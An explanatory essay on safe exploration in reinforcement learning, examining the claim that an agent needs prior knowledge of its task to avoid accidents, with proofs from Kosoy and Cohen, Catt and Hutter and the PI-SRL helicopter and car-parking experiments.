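# Why safe exploration in high-risk environments requires prior knowledge of the task: the argument and its limits

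## What the claim says and where it was made

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error where some errors would do unacceptable damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and observing the resulting rewards. Most methods in the field start the agent with no information about its task, so it learns which actions are bad by taking them. This is harmless in a video game, but it can destroy a real helicopter.

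In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2012, García and Fernández (2014) concluded from this that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid accidents unless it has some prior knowledge of the task. A high-risk environment is one in which some available actions lead to damage or a dead end that is unacceptable even once. García and Fernández (2015) repeated the claim in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with two important changes of wording.

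### The hovering helicopter

Both works rely on the same example, a task from a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The agent controls a simulated helicopter and must keep it as close as possible to a fixed point despite wind. At every time step, the agent receives the state, twelve numbers that describe the helicopter's position, velocity, rotation and orientation. It then chooses an action, four numbers that work the controls. The wind and the helicopter's mechanics determine the next state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is larger the closer the helicopter hovers to its target.

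An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes. The simulator registers a crash when the helicopter's speed exceeds 5 metres per second along any axis, it drifts more than 20 metres, it spins faster than two full turns per second, or its orientation is more than 30 degrees off. A crash brings a very large negative reward.

A rule that says which action to take in each state is a policy. The usual mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Its defining property is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

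R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

At the start the agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to explore, taking actions with uncertain results to learn about the environment. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one that currently looks best. Even with ε at 0.01, a full helicopter episode would contain about 60 random control inputs. García and Fernández warned that such strategies can crash the helicopter constantly, especially when ε is high.

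### Error states, risk and traps

The vocabulary for accidents is older than the claim. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, an article that dates from 2005, singled out a set Φ of error states: states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter, and in which the agent's control ends. The risk of a state x under a policy π is then the probability that a run which starts in x and follows π ends in an error state:

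ρ^π(x) = P(xᵢ ∈ Φ for some i | x₀ = x).

The risk is 1 if x is an error state and 0 if the run has already ended harmlessly. In any other state, it depends on the policy. For example, the risk of the same hover is close to 0 under a good controller and close to 1 under random inputs.

Geibel and Wysotzki treat risk as separate from the return and look for the highest return among policies whose risk stays below a limit chosen by the user. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The agent could simply receive a huge penalty for an explosion and maximise its return, but the return measures the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to put the harm of an explosion on the same scale when human lives are at stake. A penalty also leaves the probability of the explosion unknown. They also distinguish risk from the variance of the return, which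 much of the earlier literature had treated as the risk. In a small grid world with goals and error states, they found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goals as fast as possible.

García and Fernández adopted this definition and specified that damage counts whether it is to the agent, the learning system, or anyone or anything else. They also pointed out that an agent can estimate the risk function from experience with ordinary learning methods, but only by repeatedly entering error states.

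The 2015 survey added the notion of a trap. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, attributed the difficulty of learning by acting to traps. An agent that does not yet know its environment will make mistakes early on, and it can do well in the end only if it can still recover from them. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy still attains the best long-run average reward (strictly, the best upper limit of that average). A trap is a state from which no policy can attain that reward.

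Error states and traps overlap but are not the same. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, mention skiers who avoid valleys with no lift out, where they would be stuck but unhurt. More seriously, an error state may not be a trap. Any single finite loss disappears from a long-run average, so an environment can be recoverable in Ryabko and Hutter's sense even though one of the agent's early mistakes injured somebody. A real helicopter that crashes is in both an error state and a trap, since it cannot recover on its own, but a simulated one is not, because somebody restarts the program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that most deep reinforcement learning research takes place in simulation, where unacceptable outcomes do not exist.

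### The two wordings

García and Fernández made the claim in their 2012 paper, at the end of a list of criticisms of random exploration. They first objected that random exploration wastes time in regions where no good policy lies and needs more data than a real robot can gather. They then wrote that without "a certain amount of prior knowledge about the task", it is "impossible to avoid undesirable situations in high-risk environments". Their reason is that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, and the visit may itself do the damage. A faster learner would solve the problems with time and data, but it could still cause damage on its first visit to such a state.

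The survey repeats the passage with two changes. It says it is impossible "to completely avoid" such situations, and it calls the knowledge the agent lacks "external knowledge", defined in parentheses as knowledge "not coming from interaction between the agent and the system".

The word "completely" corrects the claim by weakening it. Taken literally, the 2012 sentence means that an agent without prior knowledge cannot avoid even one undesirable situation. That is false, because an agent that has crashed by tilting too far can learn to tilt less. The later sentence means only that such an agent cannot avoid all of them. Even this needs a charitable reading, since the agent might pick safe actions throughout by luck. "Avoid" therefore has to mean something like "reliably avoid".

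The change from "prior" to "external" widens which knowledge counts. Taken literally, "prior" excludes help that arrives after learning starts, such as an experienced pilot taking over the controls halfway through training. The 2012 method already relied on a helper of this kind, so the old word fitted badly. In the new, wider sense, prior knowledge is any information about the task that does not come from the agent's own interaction with it. This includes the pilot's help, recorded flights, a physical model of the rotor, and an engineer's assumption that similar control inputs have similar effects.

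Under this definition, anything the agent knows about the system before first contact is external knowledge. The claim is therefore close to a truism, because an agent without external knowledge starts with no information about which actions are dangerous. That makes the claim hard to refute, but it also shifts the argument to what knowledge somebody supplied and how they got it. For example, an agent might learn on one helicopter and then move to another. Its knowledge is external to the second helicopter, although all of it may have come from crashes on the first. García and Fernández count such transfer between tasks as a way to supply initial knowledge, and they concede that learning the source task safely is not always possible.

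The reason they give is also narrower than the claim. It concerns random exploration, but the claim covers every agent without external knowledge, including cautious ones that never act at random. Showing that the claim holds for those agents takes a proof, not just an example.

Later papers have mostly repeated the requirement behind the claim. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites the survey and says an agent should "learn about unsafe states without visiting them"; its examples include a personal assistant that must never write certain emails and a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) adds that people and animals learn to avoid permanently damaging states they have never experienced, for instance because others tell them. In the survey's terms, what others tell them is external knowledge.

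### What "avoid" can mean

If avoiding accidents strictly means making certain that none ever happens, prior knowledge makes little difference, at least for most physical systems. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that there is typically a very small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system, and Geibel and Wysotzki write that in general it is impossible to avoid error states completely. A freak gust can bring down a helicopter even if the pilot knows everything about it. If every policy carries some risk, even a fully informed agent cannot meet this standard, and the words "without prior knowledge" add nothing to the claim.

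A more usable requirement is that, with high probability, no accident happens. Moldovan and Abbeel build their method on a requirement of this type. The user picks a safety level δ, and an exploration policy counts as safe if, whenever someone recalls the helicopter, the agent can return it to its starting state with probability at least δ. Their algorithm computes this probability from a belief about how the environment behaves. The user must supply that belief before the first step, because without it the agent has nothing from which to compute the probability.

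For a learner, the probability should also cover the whole of training. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function describes one run under one fixed policy, but small risks add up over many runs. Suppose each episode has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. Over 5,000 episodes, the number in the 2012 helicopter comparison, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent.

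The weakest safety requirement is that the agent have few accidents. García and Fernández counted crashes to compare algorithms, which is sensible, but if "safe" meant only "few accidents", the claim that safe exploration requires prior knowledge would be false. In an environment with only three hazards, an agent that can recognise each hazard after one encounter, and remember it, can limit itself to three accidents without outside help. That may be acceptable where an accident means a scratched bumper, but such an environment is not high-risk, since in a high-risk environment one accident is already too many.

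The claim is most interesting when "avoid" means keeping the probability of any accident during the whole of learning below some small limit. Under that reading, prior knowledge can make a difference, and a learner without it may be unable to stay below the limit.

### Necessary and not sufficient

The claim is that prior knowledge is necessary for an agent's safety, but not that it is sufficient. García and Fernández wrote in 2012 that initial knowledge is not enough to prevent the accidents that come with later exploration. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, copies the behaviour of a safe but mediocre controller and then varies it in search of something better, and they call it completely safe only as long as it stops at copying. To outperform the controller, an agent has to enter regions it does not know, where it may reach an error state. On a close reading, they call only the visit to unknown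 regions inevitable, while an accident remains possible.

One of their comparisons shows how little a safe starting policy can help. They gave the risk-sensitive method of Geibel and Wysotzki the same crash-free helicopter policy that their own algorithm started from. The helicopter still crashed. At the settings that gave most weight to risk, crashes became considerably rarer only around episode 3,000, once the agent had learned its risk function. This was a simulation comparing a rival method with their own, but the result makes sense, because a safe policy gives the agent one way of flying that works without showing how far it can depart from it before the helicopter crashes.

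The claim also does not specify how much knowledge is "a certain amount", or what kind is needed. An agent with a perfect wind forecast has knowledge about the task, but it could not work out from the forecast alone which control inputs end in a crash. The claim alone is therefore not enough to recommend any particular method.

García and Fernández nevertheless used it to motivate a family of methods, which they group by how the agent receives the knowledge. Initialisation uses examples or earlier information to set the agent's starting point, so that it begins in the relevant part of the state space. In learning from demonstrations, a teacher performs the task, and the agent derives a policy from the recordings without interacting with the real system. In teacher advice, a person or a simple controller suggests actions during learning, either when the agent asks or when the teacher chooses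 to. The role of teacher advice in the survey is to keep the agent away from catastrophic states while it explores, which initialisation does not do. Alongside these methods, García and Fernández discuss risk-directed exploration, in which the agent is guided by a measure of danger that it must first learn for itself.

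## Why trial and error alone cannot avoid an unknown danger

To cover every agent without external knowledge, and not only those that explore at random, the argument of García and Fernández needs four premises:

1. The agent's own visits are its only source of information about which states are bad.
2. Nothing the agent observes in other states bears on whether this one is bad.
3. Nothing can undo the harm or make up for it.
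4. To learn the task, the agent must take actions it has never taken before.

Premises 1 and 2 mean that the agent cannot tell a dangerous untried action from a harmless one, because it knows nothing about either. Given premise 4, an agent that eventually tries every action will run into any danger there is. This is not a disaster if the agent can start again, as in a video game. But premise 3 makes the accident unacceptable, because the agent learns about the danger only when it can no longer use the information.

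Without premise 4, an agent that already has a harmless action can keep repeating it and never have an accident. But on its first step the agent has not tried any action, so it may face the danger even if it is not trying to learn.

### Two environments that look the same

Kosoy (2019) proves this argument with a small example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in state s₁ and can take action a or b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes b, it moves permanently to state s₂, where every action gives a reward of 0. A second environment is identical except that the roles of a and b are swapped.

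Before its first action, the agent has observed nothing that could distinguish the two environments. Whatever its algorithm, it must therefore pick a with the same probability p in both. It falls into the trap on the first step with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger one is at least a half:

max(p, 1 − p) ≥ 1/2.

The best the agent can do is toss a coin. A better algorithm or a faster computer would not help, because there are no data yet, and neither would caution, because the agent has to try one of the two actions first. If the agent knows it is in one of these two environments, its first step tells it which action is the trap. If it takes a and receives a reward of 1, it knows that b is the trap. If it receives 0, it knows it should have taken b, but it is already trapped and cannot use that knowledge.

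Kosoy states the result in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. An agent counts as learning its environment if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Here the best policy earns N over N steps, and an agent that starts with the wrong action earns nothing. The expected regret is therefore at least N/2 in at least one of the two environments, an average of at least 1/2 per step however large N is.

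The agent in this example may know in advance that there are two states and two actions, that exactly one action leads to the trap, and that the trap is permanent. It lacks only the one bit of information that identifies the action that leads to the trap. An engineer who supplies that bit reduces the probability of failure from a half to zero. Without it, the probability stays at a half, whatever else the agent knows.

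Suppose the engineer has only partial knowledge and is 90 per cent confident that the first environment is the real one. The agent should then pick a, which has a 10 per cent chance of failing by the engineer's estimate but is certain to fail if the second environment is real. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that holds in both environments, but an agent can still have good odds if its designer has a trustworthy estimate of which one is real.

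### How the danger adds up

Suppose the agent faces ten such choices in a row, each with its own trap, and knowing where one trap is gives no information about the others. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to place the traps, and any given sequence of ten actions avoids all ten traps in exactly one of them. Averaged over all placements, every agent therefore survives with probability 1/1,024, whether or not it randomises. For at least one placement, its chance of survival must be 1/1,024 or lower.

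This depends heavily on premise 2. If the agent knows that the same action is safe all ten times, it only has to guess the first time. If it survives, it can repeat that action, so its chance of surviving all ten goes back up to a half.

Most real actions have less than a 50 per cent chance of being fatal, but small risks add up. If an agent tries 100 new actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being fatal, it survives them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To keep the total risk down to 1 per cent, each action could have at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal.

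The 1 per cent in this calculation is itself prior knowledge. Somebody must have taken it from accidents with similar machines, derived it from a physical model or guessed it. An agent that knows nothing about its environment has no reason to assume 1 per cent rather than 50 per cent or 0.001 per cent. The chance of surviving all 100 actions is less than one in 10³⁰ if the risk per action is 50 per cent, but 99.9 per cent if the risk is 0.001 per cent.

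The agent cannot estimate the figure from the actions it has already tried. If it concluded after 50 harmless actions that fatal ones are rare, it would be assuming that the remaining 50 resemble those it has tried, which premise 2 rules out. The estimate would also come late, after the agent had taken half the risks.

### Safety without learning

A small change to Kosoy's example shows the one exception to the argument. Suppose someone tells the agent that action a is safe and gives a reward of 1 forever. Action b either leads to the trap or gives a reward of 2 forever, and the agent does not know which. It can avoid all harm by repeating a.

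Until the agent tries action b, it observes exactly the same thing in the environment where b is a trap as in the one where b is the better action. The probability q that it ever tries b must therefore be the same in both. This gives it probability q of falling into the trap in the first environment and probability 1 − q of never trying the better action in the second. A safe agent needs q close to 0 and an agent that learns the best policy needs q close to 1, so no agent can be reliably safe in the first environment and reliably learn the best policy in the second.

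PI-SRL, the helicopter algorithm of García and Fernández, has the same trade-off. As long as it only copies its controller, it is safe but finds nothing new.

For some tasks, safety without learning is acceptable. If a helicopter only has to hover reasonably well, its owner may be happy to leave the controller alone, but someone has to know that the controller is safe. An agent without such help might find a harmless action by luck and repeat it, but it may not stay harmless. A motor that runs at full power for one minute without damage may overheat after ten. To conclude that repetition is safe, the agent has to know something about how its environment works, for example that the action returned it to the same state.

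### How the standard theory avoids the problem

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to have slowly growing regret. These proofs are consistent with the two-environment example because, as Kosoy explains, they typically avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment contains no traps. Others divide the agent's life into episodes and either return the agent to the starting state after each one or define regret so that past mistakes no longer count.

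The second definition of regret compares the agent's policy in the current episode with the best policy for that episode, given what the agent did in earlier episodes. Suppose an agent falls into a permanent trap during the first of 1,000 episodes. From the second episode on, even the best policy earns nothing there, so the agent has no further regret. By this measure it loses at most one episode's worth of reward, although it has lost the reward from nearly all 1,000 episodes.

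Algorithms designed for this setting can therefore explore without avoiding danger. Kosoy points out that those with slow-growing regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have a phase of random exploration. Most methods with guarantees thus assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Neither assumption holds for a spaceship or a surgical robot that can't be trained in a sufficiently accurate simulator. Kosoy concludes that overcoming the problem clearly requires prior knowledge, but does not consider this a very demanding requirement. For any task that people can already do, the knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

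The usual form of the no-traps assumption is ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Ryabko and Hutter found this stronger than necessary, since an agent only needs to recover high rewards, not return to a particular state. But they also found that recovery must be fast, not merely possible.

Ryabko and Hutter explain the condition with two people. Person A takes k actions, some of them bad, and then realises how the environment works. Person B acts optimally from the start. They call the environment value-stable if A can catch up with B, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. They prove that for any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy attains the best long-run average reward in each of them.

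Speed matters even when no single mistake is irreversible. In one example, action a always gives a reward of 1, and action b normally gives 0. In some of the possible environments, however, b starts to give 2 once the agent has taken a at least a certain number of times and has taken b more times in a row than it has ever taken a. To rule this out after a million uses of a, the agent must give up reward for over a million steps. The required number of a's differs between environments, so the agent has to repeat such tests at ever greater length. If b never gives a reward, these tests keep pulling the agent's average reward down to a half or less. Ryabko and Hutter prove that no policy attains the best long-run average reward in all of these environments.

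They also consider environments where mistakes can't be undone. For each environment, they define a worst-case optimal value, which is the long-run average reward the agent can still obtain after the most damaging history. Under a condition similar to value-stability, a single policy achieves at least this value in every environment of a countable collection. In Kosoy's pair, however, the value is 0 because the worst history ends in the trap, so even a policy that enters the trap immediately meets the guarantee.

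### A theorem about agents that explore enough

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, found that even a less ambitious goal does not make exploration safe. They consider an agent that acts without resets and cannot rule out any environment that a computer program could describe. The environment may have hidden states, depend on the whole past, or change its rules later.

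The agent's value at a given time is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value attainable from its current position, with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between these two values, averaged over time, approaches zero.

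The goal is modest because it judges the agent only from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as it can from there, whereas slow-growing regret would require it to do about as well as was possible from the start. Cohen and colleagues show that even this goal is dangerous.

The theorem applies to any event, including the destruction of the agent. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event, with at least some fixed probability ε, by following a particular computable policy for a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent gets no more recognisable opportunities to cause it.

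The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption: in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1, so there is no way to get almost maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent in the latter state "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself in the first place.

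The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose in some recurring situation the agent takes action b nine times and then never again. Imagine a second environment identical to the true one except that the tenth use of b brings maximal rewards forever. A program could describe this environment, so the agent must do well in it too.

But an agent that never takes b a tenth time makes the same observations in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the second, it keeps passing up a value of 1, while under the No Heaven Assumption its own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the agent's optimality. The same reasoning applies after ten uses of b, or a million, and to whole sequences of actions.

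If one of those sequences can destroy the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving m separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. If ε is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7 per cent. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for which either the event happens or the opportunities for it become so rare that they no longer make up a positive share of the agent's time.

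This is the same two-environment argument, with the possibility of a very high reward replacing the second trap. It applies even to an agent that survived its early choices and learned from them, because no amount of experience can rule out a different result on the next attempt. But the theorem sets no deadline, so an agent could satisfy it and still survive for longer than its owner has any practical use for it.

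Cohen and colleagues also simulated three algorithms designed for asymptotic optimality. The simulated world was a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps, and each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three algorithms explored until they fell into a trap, and averaged over 20 runs, they did worse than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

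The authors conclude that the field's familiar goals are unsuitable for dangerous environments and that researchers on safe exploration need to work out what they are trying to achieve. They also doubt how widely results that assume ergodicity apply, since an algorithm that relies on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false. They suggest following the example of parents, who spend years keeping their children's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

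### Bayesian agents and other replies

Michael Cohen presented the paper in a LessWrong post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*. He wrote that exploration is unsafe and advised that an agent leave it to a person or another trusted entity. Wei Dai asked in a comment why the conclusion was not simply to replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each possible environment, called a prior, and maximises its expected reward. It may stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worthwhile.

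The paper gives an example of such an agent. One action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to the possibility that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops trying. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, because the action might have started to give 1 at step 200, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

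Cohen replied to Dai that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. The agent therefore still has to trade off learning against staying safe, and nothing ensures that it balances them correctly. This seems right, and it means that the knowledge in a Bayes-optimal agent's prior limits how safe the agent can be. For example, the agent will keep opening untried doors if its prior makes heaven likely enough behind each one.

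Another commenter objected that the theorem requires good performance even in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this will not happen, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent either to forgo some knowledge or to risk destruction. The objection does limit the theorem, which does not cover an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. But prior knowledge is what allows an agent to rule them out, so the objection supports the claim that such knowledge is necessary.

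A draft entry for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, offered the most constructive reply in the same discussion. Its author agreed that exploring with no violations at all would require a mentor who already avoids them, but argued that an agent with a good model of its environment can still explore safely where it is uncertain about the outcome but confident that no lasting harm will result. People do this when they try a new food, unsure whether they will like it but quite sure that it is not poisonous. That confidence needs a basis, such as other people having eaten the food, and the agent's model likewise has to be accurate about dangers the agent has not encountered.

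### Which premise each remedy gives up

Premise 1 no longer holds if the agent is given demonstrations of safe behaviour, because it then learns about danger from a source other than its own visits. Premise 2 no longer holds if the agent has a model of the environment or assumes that similar actions have similar effects, because it can then use what it observes in one state to draw conclusions about states it has not visited.

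Premise 3 does not hold in a simulator, because the agent can restart after a crash. But what the agent learns there applies to the real machine only if the two are sufficiently alike, and assuming that they are means giving up premise 2 as well. A backup policy also weakens premise 3, because it can bring the agent back from a possibly dangerous state before the harm becomes irreversible, but only if there is enough time to turn back.

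A mentor makes premise 4 unnecessary to the extent that the mentor, rather than the agent, takes the untried actions. Kosoy's algorithm, for instance, delegates an action to an adviser whenever it cannot establish that its own choice is safe. An agent that only repeats a known safe action also does without premise 4, but it cannot improve. Methods that explore without any known safe policy cannot rule out accidents in this way, so they have to treat harm as something that later success can justify, which contradicts premise 3.

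## Demonstrations of safe behaviour

A demonstration records the states a person or program passed through while performing the task and the action it took in each. In the example with ten traps in a row, an agent without help survives with an average probability of 1/1,024. An agent with one demonstration that avoids all ten traps is certain to survive if it repeats the same actions and the environment responds in the same way. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post on early work in this area, describes a similar advantage in finding rewards. A novice may memorise a difficult sequence of actions after one demonstration, while the experience needed to find it by accident could grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

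The record of a demonstration shows only that an action did no harm in a certain state on one occasion, not why the demonstrator avoided other actions. A pilot who never tilts the helicopter more than 10 degrees may know that it crashes at 11, or may prefer a gentle flight, and the record would look the same either way. An agent that only copies the pilot doesn't need to know the reason, but one that has to outperform the pilot needs to know where the danger starts.

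### Copying a controller

PI-SRL, the algorithm of García and Fernández, treats states close to the demonstrated ones as safe and all others as risky. It needs a controller that can perform the task without accidents, even if not very well, and that can take over later when the agent is in an unfamiliar state.

The algorithm first copies this controller into a memory called a case base. Each case consists of a state and the action to take there. When the agent enters a new state s, it looks for the most similar stored state, measuring similarity by the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers:

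d(s, sᵢ) = √((s₁ − sᵢ₁)² + (s₂ − sᵢ₂)² + …).

If the nearest stored state is within a threshold θ, the new state counts as known, and the agent performs the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states while the controller is running, so a state is known if it is no farther from a stored state than the system typically moves in one time step.

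The case base starts empty, so at first every state is unknown. In an unknown state the controller chooses the action, and the agent stores it as a new case. In a known state the agent uses its own memory. In a simulated car-parking task, the controller chose almost all the actions at the start and almost none after 40 to 50 trials. If the memory grows too large, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

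García and Fernández recorded the hovering helicopter's controller for 100 episodes and stored all 600,000 cases, but the agent that used them crashed continually. They explain that the current state never exactly matches a stored one, so the copied action is always slightly wrong. These small errors add up until the helicopter reaches states the controller never visited, where even the nearest stored case is very different and its action may be badly wrong.

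PI-SRL copied the same controller without a crash, although it stored fewer than 50,000 cases. It probably succeeded because the copy was already flying while the agent collected these cases. When the copy's errors took the helicopter into unfamiliar states, the controller supplied the right action. A long record of the controller flying alone contains few such corrections. Storing everything did work for car parking, so the difficulty depends on the task.

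### Searching close to the copy

In its second step, PI-SRL varies the stored actions in search of better ones. In a known state, it draws the action from a normal distribution centred on the stored one, with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, the controller serves as a simple backup policy, taking over until the agent is back in a known state.

After each episode, the agent updates its memory only if the total reward was within 5 per cent of the best episode so far. For a known state, it replaces the stored action with the varied one if

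r + γV(s′) > V(s),

where r is the reward it received, V is its estimate of the return from a state, and s′ is the state that followed. In other words, it keeps a change that turned out better than expected. It also adds the unknown states it visited, with the controller's actions, so the known region gradually moves towards better behaviour.

The results depend heavily on the noise level, σ. In car parking, García and Fernández ran 500 trials at each setting and averaged over ten runs. With σ at 9 × 10⁻⁴, the car never hit anything, but it parked only slightly better than the original copy. With σ at 9 × 10⁻², it earned the highest reward, about 6.1 per trial against 4.75 for the controller, but it collided 78.8 times on average, roughly one trial in six. With σ ten times higher still, it collided more and earned less.

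The helicopter experiment ran 5,000 episodes per setting. The three lowest noise settings, including no noise, produced no crashes. The best of these had a total reward of −18.01 × 10⁷, far below the −7.57 × 10⁷ of the high-risk setting, which produced some crashes. A rival evolutionary method that had won the 2009 competition scored slightly higher, at −7.13 × 10⁷, but crashed much more often.

The best of the crash-free settings averaged about −36,000 per episode, whereas the copy scored about −85,000 before it began to explore. The agent therefore seems to have improved a great deal in this task without crashing once. There was still a trade-off between safety and learning, and García and Fernández call the performance of the crash-free settings weak.

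Whether an agent can safely improve on its demonstrations depends on where the better policies lie. When the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, good behaviour meant keeping the pole upright and the cart in the middle of its track, far from any failure, so the agent became safer as it improved. In the high-risk runs, it failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and only 117 times in the next 8,000. In car parking, by contrast, the controller took a long way around an obstacle, and the agent found shorter routes that passed closer to it. García and Fernández concede that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error states, their algorithm's exploration will often end in an error.

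This follows from how PI-SRL defines risk. The threshold θ measures how unfamiliar a state is, so it classes a harmless new state as risky and a familiar state one bad action away from a wall as safe. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) also objected that the straight-line distance PI-SRL uses may not be a useful measure in many situations. For example, two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but the same turn of the steering wheel may be safe at one and cause a collision at the other.

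The demonstrations also do not show how large σ can safely be. They protect the agent while it copies them, but σ, the most important setting for its later exploration, still has to be found by trial and error. García and Fernández recommend starting at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising it until the agent performs well or the damage becomes high. This is reasonable in a simulation, but the owner of a real helicopter would find the limit by exceeding it.

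### Bad teachers and changed conditions

García and Fernández also tested worse starting policies for the helicopter, all at the high-risk setting. With a starting policy that occasionally crashed, the agent crashed more during learning than with a crash-free one, but still learned a near-optimal policy. With one that crashed in almost every episode, the agent crashed even more and did not improve beyond a mediocre result. In both cases, crashes were most frequent early in learning because the known region started close to the error states.

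A good teacher may also stop being safe if conditions change. In the car-parking task, small random errors disturbed the steering even when the agent was not exploring. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 while the agent copied its controller. García and Fernández then raised this to 0.3 and set σ, the noise the agent itself added, to zero. The car hit the wall repeatedly, and with still more steering noise it collided in every episode.

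The stored actions and the controller had not changed, but the steering errors carried the car out of the region where the demonstrations applied. A real car with worn steering could have the same problem. A demonstration is therefore evidence of safety only for conditions similar to those of the recording, and the agent cannot tell from the recording how similar they have to be.

### Learning a model from the teacher

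A demonstration also contains information about the environment, because it records what happened after each action. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use it in this way. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. A teacher performs the task a number of times, and the algorithm records the states and actions.
2. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from all records so far and computes a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward in the resulting model.
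3. It runs this policy several times on the real system. If the average total reward is close enough to the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the new records to the old ones and returns to step 2.

Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees, such as E³, are designed to steer towards states where they cannot yet predict what will happen. Abbeel and Ng point out that this could crash a helicopter or blow up a chemical plant. Their own algorithm always runs the policy it currently estimates to be best, so it has no separate exploration phase.

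Let U(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in one trial, and let π_T be the teacher's policy. The user chooses an acceptable shortfall α and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops with a policy that satisfies

U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α.

They also prove that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ, the length of a trial, the maximum reward and the size of the problem.

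The proof first shows that, with enough demonstrations, the model correctly predicts how well the teacher's policy performs, and that this remains true as the algorithm adds data. The algorithm chooses a new policy only if the model predicts that it will perform about as well as the teacher's or better. If the new policy then does much worse than the teacher's on the real system, the prediction was too high, so the policy must have entered situations that the model predicts badly. The records from those situations improve the model, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate enough.

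The guarantee requires the agent to know everything about the task, including the reward for every state, except the transition probabilities. The environment must either have finitely many states and actions or follow equations that are linear in known features of the state, plus random noise. The algorithm must also be able to start new trials, so a wrecked helicopter would need to be replaced. The teacher must also provide enough demonstrations. For a toy task with ten states, two actions, ten steps per trial, rewards of at most 1 per step, a shortfall of 1 and a 5 per cent probability of failure, the number sufficient for the proof is about 17 trillion. Far fewer may suffice in practice, but the theorem does not prove this.

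More importantly for safety, the theorem limits how many rounds are unsuccessful, but not how much harm they do. A policy counts as unsuccessful if it earns too little reward, whether the helicopter drifted slightly or hit the ground. The proof relies on new policies reaching situations where the model's predictions are wrong. The algorithm takes actions whose results it cannot predict, even though it isn't designed to reach such situations.

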